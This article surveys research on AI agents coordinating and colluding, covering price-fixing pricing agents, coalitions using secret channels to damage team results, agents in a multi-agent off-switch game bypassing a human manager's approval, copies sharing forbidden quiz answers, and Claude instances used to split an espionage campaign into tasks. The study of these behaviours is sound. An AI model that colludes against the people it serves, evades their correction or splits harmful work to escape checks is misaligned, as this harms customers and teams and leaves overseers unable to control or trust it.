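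Nearly all the groups settled on one word, and the larger the group, the more predictable that word was. With one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 60% of the time. That rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100, and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. In a small group, a few early matches can, by chance, fill most of the agents' memories with either word. In a large group, chance averages out, and the result depends on how the model responds to what it remembers.

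A group may not settle on the word that a single agent would choose, so testing one agent may not reveal the group's convention. Llama agents tested alone preferred one word of one pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For the pair "her" and "his", agents from four models had nearly the same individual leanings, yet groups of two of the models settled on "her" and groups of the other two on "his". Two large groups of the same model should end up with the same convention even if they never meet, while groups running on different models may not.

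### How many copies have to match

Whether more copies make coordination easier depends on what the task requires. Suppose that each copy goes to the same obvious place half the time, and otherwise to a place that nobody else chooses:

| Chance that | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a given copy meets at least one other | 25% | 47% | 50% |
| all the copies meet | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
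| no two copies meet | 75% | 19% | 1% |

Similarity helps most in tasks of the first kind, where one match is enough, such as the quiz or leaving information where another copy will find it. A plan that fails unless every copy joins gets harder as the group grows, even if the copies are very alike. If each goes to the obvious place 99% of the time, ten copies all meet in 90% of attempts, but 100 copies do so in only 37%. They would do better with several attempts, or if they could see where the others had gone. When copies must divide up jobs in a queue or parts of a program, their similarity is a disadvantage, because they tend to pick the same one until something tells them apart.

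Agreeing on a page title is also much simpler than agreeing on most plans. Two Gemma copies choose the same title 64% of the time, so if a plan required five independent choices like this, they would agree on all five about 11% of the time. Nobody has measured how well large groups of the strongest models coordinate this way. Tan and colleagues ran their large groups almost entirely on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and turned off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning. Their copies also began with nearly identical instructions, and copies that had worked on different tasks for days might agree less often.

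## When cooperation between AI systems works against people

Tan and colleagues called it collusion when the quiz copies shared answers, because the instructions forbade sharing. If the instructions had allowed it, the same behaviour would have been teamwork. Any definition of collusion therefore has to refer to something besides the cooperation itself, such as secrecy, harm, or what people wanted from the agents.

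### What counts as collusion

In everyday use, collusion is roughly a secret agreement, but researchers often add requirements. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules set by the agents' designer and benefits the agents at others' expense.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) does not require secrecy in its definition, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at its expense. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) states the condition formally in terms of payoffs. Collusion must give every colluder a higher payoff than it would otherwise get, and every victim a lower one.

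*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines collusion most broadly, as unwanted cooperation. This definition also covers agents that have no conflict of interest to overcome but are all pursuing the wrong goal.

These definitions give different answers in simple cases:

| Case | Secret agreement? | Joint gain at a victim's expense? | Unwanted cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers keep prices high by watching each other's public listings | No | Yes | Yes |
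| A monitoring program has agreed to tell its operators, without warning the culprit, when an AI agent tries to break into a server | Yes | Yes, if the culprit counts as a victim | No |
| Copies post quiz answers on an open page despite a rule against it | No | Only if the person who set the quiz counts as a victim | Yes |

A test based on secrecy would misclassify all three cases. It would also exclude most of what the OpenAI agents did in July 2026, since the investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide their message board from people.

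Defining collusion by joint gain has a different weakness, because many harmless activities also have losers. Helping a friend improve a business plan leaves the friend's competitors worse off, but nobody calls this collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) adds that fixed labels are a problem, because an agent can collude at one stage of a game and be a victim at another. The joint-gain definition does handle some odd cases well. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Presumably nobody bought it, so neither seller gained and, by this definition, the programs were not colluding.

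Defining collusion as unwanted cooperation gives the right answer each time, but only because whoever applies the definition must make the difficult judgement. Some people who work on AI safety accept this and argue that collusion is just cooperation we dislike. Agents need the same abilities, such as dividing work and acting on one another's findings, to build software together as to cheat on a test together. Developers deliberately train these abilities, so they can't expect to remove them only where they are unwelcome. What people dislike also depends on the circumstances. An agreement between rival companies to hold back a product is normally a cartel, but many people would welcome an agreement of the same form between AI companies to slow down a dangerous kind of training.

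Critics of this argument reply that secrecy is a real difference. Agents building software together can tell anyone what they are doing, but a monitoring program that covers for a misbehaving agent has to deceive its operators. Developers could therefore train models to refuse any agreement they would have to hide, without first working out which kinds of cooperation are good. This rule would block some legitimate work, such as an authorised test of a company's defences that its staff must not know about, and it would not stop sellers from matching each other's public prices. It might still be a useful rule, but it doesn't define collusion.

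### Three conditions that make cooperation harmful

Cooperation between AI systems can work against people when the systems' shared aim differs from what people want. Cooperation makes a group better at pursuing any aim, including a mistaken one. Copies of the same system are especially at risk of sharing a mistaken aim, because any flaw in the system's training is present in all of them.

A group of AI systems can also do what no member could do alone. According to Anderson, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude instances then carried out. Those instances did not have to share the hackers' aim or even know about it. Groups may also behave worse than their members would. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically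 than the same model did alone.

Cooperation can also harm people who rely on the agents to compete or to judge independently. Customers rely on sellers to undercut one another, and a company may rely on one AI system to check another's work. If the agents cooperate instead, people lose that protection even if the agents intend no harm.

Agents can lose their independent judgement without colluding. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but adding the facts that only individual agents knew made the other option clearly better. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agreement among four agents after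 a discussion may therefore be less reliable than the judgement of one well-informed agent.

### How a cartel holds together

Markets are the best-studied case in which people rely on competition. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains when sellers can keep prices high without an enforceable agreement.

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product, each with the same cost per unit, and customers buy from whichever seller is cheapest. If the sellers compete, they undercut one another until the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. If they all keep the price high, they share a profit of, say, 120 in every round. A seller that charges slightly less than the others takes almost the whole 120 for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and the seller that undercut them earns nothing more.

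Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that stays in the cartel gets

(120/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 120 / (*n*(1 − δ)),

and a seller that undercuts gets 120. Staying is at least as good if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. For a seller that can borrow and lend freely, this is the same as a limit on the interest rate:

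| Sellers | Profit each per round | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 40 | 2/3 | 50% |
| 8 | 15 | 7/8 | 14% |

With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose if the cartel collapses and more customers to gain by undercutting the others. If the shares are unequal, a seller with share *s* needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to stay in the cartel, so the smallest seller is the most likely to undercut the others.

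The threshold of seven eighths can be easy to meet when software sets the prices, because a round can be very short. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a profit due tomorrow is worth 99.97% of the same profit today. If sellers could respond to undercutting within a day, the formula would allow a cartel of more than 3,800 of them. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop a cartel of pricing programs. The programs would still have to settle on a price, detect undercutting, and cope with new sellers attracted by the profits. The formula also shows only that a cartel could last. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will form one.

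Sellers don't need this patience if they all aim to maximize their combined profit. When one of eight such sellers undercuts the rest, it gains 105 and the other seven together lose 105, so the total doesn't rise. The seller therefore has no reason to undercut, even if it considers only the current round. Copies of one model that work for rival shops are in this position only if they aim to maximize the shops' combined profit rather than just their own shop's.

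*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as a high-profit arrangement that harms a third party and that agents sustain by punishing those that depart from it. Simple learning algorithms have met this definition by learning to raise prices together and retaliate against undercutting. Sellers with a common objective would not meet it, because they have nobody to punish, even though their customers would pay the same high prices.

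### Language models that set prices

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. Each paid the same wholesale price and was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the agents could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

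The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price if they competed down to cost. Anthropic describes the matching prices as collusion but gives no figures for how far they stayed above the wholesale price of 10.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did measure this, with agents running on DeepSeek-R1. The agents could not talk to one another and did not know how demand depended on price. Their instructions told them to care about long-run profit:

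| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price, but settled on a higher one. Five sellers failed to sustain collusion during the experiment. Anthropic doesn't break down its results by group size, so it is unclear whether its groups of eight did better or only tried harder.

Evidence also comes from the German petrol market, where stations widely adopted pricing software from 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a finding that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors and by 28% in markets with two stations. According to Keppo and colleagues, the same research found an increase only where all the local competitors had adopted such software. That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station set its own price better.

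Differences between sellers sometimes weaken collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with one that cared only about immediate profit, the price rise shrank from 22% to 10%. It shrank to 7% when one agent saw less of its competitor's past prices than the other. When one seller was a simpler learning algorithm, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level. However, pairing a large language model with a smaller one barely reduced the rise, to 21%, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

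*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) similarly finds that mixing different language models does not by itself reduce collusion. Each model has its own tendency to collude, and the agents sort themselves into a leader and followers without being told to. Prices could therefore still be high in a market where every shop buys its pricing agent from a different company, if those companies' models all tend to collude.

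### Different goals, common means

Agents with different goals can still work together against people's wishes. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* describes how they may unite behind steps that are useful to all of them. Suppose one agent is translating a book, another is designing a chip, and a third is preparing accounts. None has a goal that involves the others' work, but all three could use more computing power or an administrator's password.

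As a group becomes larger and more varied, fewer specialised steps are useful to every member. The remaining steps help with almost any goal, such as gaining access and improving communication within the group. They probably include the steps people would least like a group of AI agents to take. Resources that agents can share freely should be especially attractive. A hundred agents can all use one password, but they would have to divide a sum of money and might fight over it. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, knowledge about the scorer was useful to agents with hundreds of different tasks.

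The post describes one version of the idea as trivial and another as false, and expresses the hope that a useful version lies in between. As a rough calculation, if a step has a 95% chance of being useful to any given agent, independently of the others, it is useful to all of ten agents 60% of the time, but to all of 100 agents less than 1% of the time. Large groups will therefore rarely have an aim that suits every member, so the argument has to be about large coalitions, which the post allows for. It also assumes that the agents' goals don't conflict and that the agents achieve more together than they could separately. Where these conditions hold, giving agents different tasks is not enough to keep them from combining.

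### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

An agent is correctable, or corrigible, if it lets people stop or change it. A well-known argument for why an agent might allow this comes from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person's approval. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows the action's value, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person will permit the action only when it is worth 10.

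An agent gains less by waiting for a person's decision if that person sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will act without asking. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) calculates how confident it must be. With the amounts of uncertainty and human error in the paper's main examples, an agent waits as long as its average estimate of the action's value is between −0.5 and 0.5.

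They then show that two agents that would each wait if alone may not wait together. In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. A manager knows how profitable the campaigns are but doesn't always choose the better option. Each agent values its own campaign at 0.48 on average and the other's at −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The agents expect these payoffs:

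| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 does better by launching. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but since agent 1 will launch, agent 2 does better by launching too. Each agent could also scrap its own campaign, but that is worse in all these cases. Both therefore bypass the manager and expect −0.10 and 0.10 respectively, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited. Waiting is risky because it lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

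These agents have a common payoff, since both want the firm to profit. They disagree only about the facts, but that is enough to make each of them act before the other's campaign can run alone. The same happens with other figures. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever one agent's estimate is above 0.3 and the other's is below −0.3, which is well inside the range in which each would wait if alone.

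The problem disappears if the effects of the agents' actions add up. One agent's choice then makes the same difference whatever the others do, so agents that would wait alone also wait together, however many there are. But even a small departure from this can make them stop waiting. Suppose an agent values its own action at 0.4, and there is a bonus of 0.15 if both agents act. If it expects the other to act, its own action is worth 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts too.

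In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if neither does. If only one waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. This is a stag hunt, so each system should wait if it is confident that the other will. Communication might help here, and in the advertising example it might bring the agents' estimates closer together. The agents in the paper's model don't communicate, and they choose simultaneously with fixed beliefs, so the model can't show how often real groups would fail this way. It does show that a group can escape correction without colluding, and that more cooperation would sometimes make the agents easier to correct.

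### What agents do with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents on a team form coalitions against the team. The agents had to schedule meetings, allocate software tasks or transfer hospital patients to maximise the team's score. All agents could use a public channel, and in some runs two also had a secret one. The researchers compared the coalition's results with those of teams that had only the public channel.

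When the two agents had ordinary instructions, they gained an advantage over their teammates in 11 of the 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude. But if the secret channel made no difference, the two agents would still come out ahead in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time by chance. A language model that rated the messages for collusion gave clearly higher scores for only two models. In one of the researchers' examples of unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

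The evidence is stronger when the coalition was instructed to maximise its own combined score. The coalition gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models, and its messages showed clear signs of collusion in 15. However, some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper".

A coalition's success depended heavily on its members. In the hospital setting, one agent controlled resources that every department needed, and coalitions that included it usually achieved their aim. When that aim was to damage the team's result, the shortfall from the best possible score rose from 4–9% to 16–30%. Coalitions made up only of departments had fewer useful actions available and were less effective. Colluders also had trouble coordinating with each other. In the software setting, some attempts to influence teammates backfired because the colluders all went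 for the task that suited them best.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied an earlier step, whether an agent accepts the means to collude. They offered agents in a bluffing card game either a private channel with a partner or a secret strategic hint, and described the offer as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The two that always refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted the same tools when the offer left out "unfair" and similar language, and four newer models showed the same pattern. Claude also refused tools openly available to all players, so its refusals were not specifically about fairness. Accepting an advantage in a game about bluffing is fairly weak evidence of how a model would treat real people. The effect of the wording is more worrying, because an agent inviting others to collude is unlikely to call the offer unfair.

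### Remedies and what they cost

Competition authorities have long experience of breaking up cartels. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) consider which of the authorities' methods would work on AI agents.

The most direct way to prevent collusion is to make it unprofitable. In the cartel of eight sellers, each earns 15 a round, so if the authorities catch colluders in one round out of ten, the fine must exceed 150. For an AI agent, the penalty could be a lower reward in training, the loss of some tools, or exclusion from a marketplace. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion between learning algorithms. Outside a simulation, it may be hard to tell which agent was responsible, or whether it was coordinating at all. An operator could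 also replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record.

Authorities also offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion. Leniency puts colluders in a prisoner's dilemma, in which confessing is the selfish choice. This should work on selfish agents that are unlike one another, but similar agents might all stay silent, for the same reason that many models cooperate with an opponent they believe to be like themselves. Agents with a common objective would have no reason to confess if confessing left the group worse off.

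Market designers can make collusion harder to sustain. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others without being noticed straight away. Regulators can stop sellers from announcing future prices, as the European Commission did with container shipping companies in 2016, or make it easier for new competitors to enter. Foxabbott and colleagues treated such measures as changes to a game and tested three that reduced collusion. But sealed bids only help if a seller wants to undercut the others, so they would do little about sellers that all want the highest total profit. Giving each agent a separate objective, or keeping one operator from controlling all the sellers, would be more effective against them.

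Variety among agents can help, depending on how they differ. The pricing experiments suggest that differences in patience, information and type of algorithm matter more than model size. Mixed groups gave only modest protection in the wiki quiz. Anderson recommends checking an agent's work with a different model, preferably from a different family.

All these remedies can also discourage cooperation that people want. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents facing heavy penalties for coordinating may stop helping one another with legitimate work. Hiding prices from competitors can also hide them from customers. Anderson notes that agents trained to keep their own goals may be harder for a rogue group to recruit, but also harder for people to correct and more likely to fight other agents.

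Agents acting as rival sellers or independent reviewers seldom need to talk in private, so little is lost by keeping them apart. But a team of agents that is building software or running a hospital can't do its job that way. For these teams, Nakamura and colleagues suggest placing stricter controls on the most influential agents, such as the one that allocated the hospital's resources, and checking what agents tell one another against shared records. Both measures limit the damage a coalition can do while still letting the agents work together.
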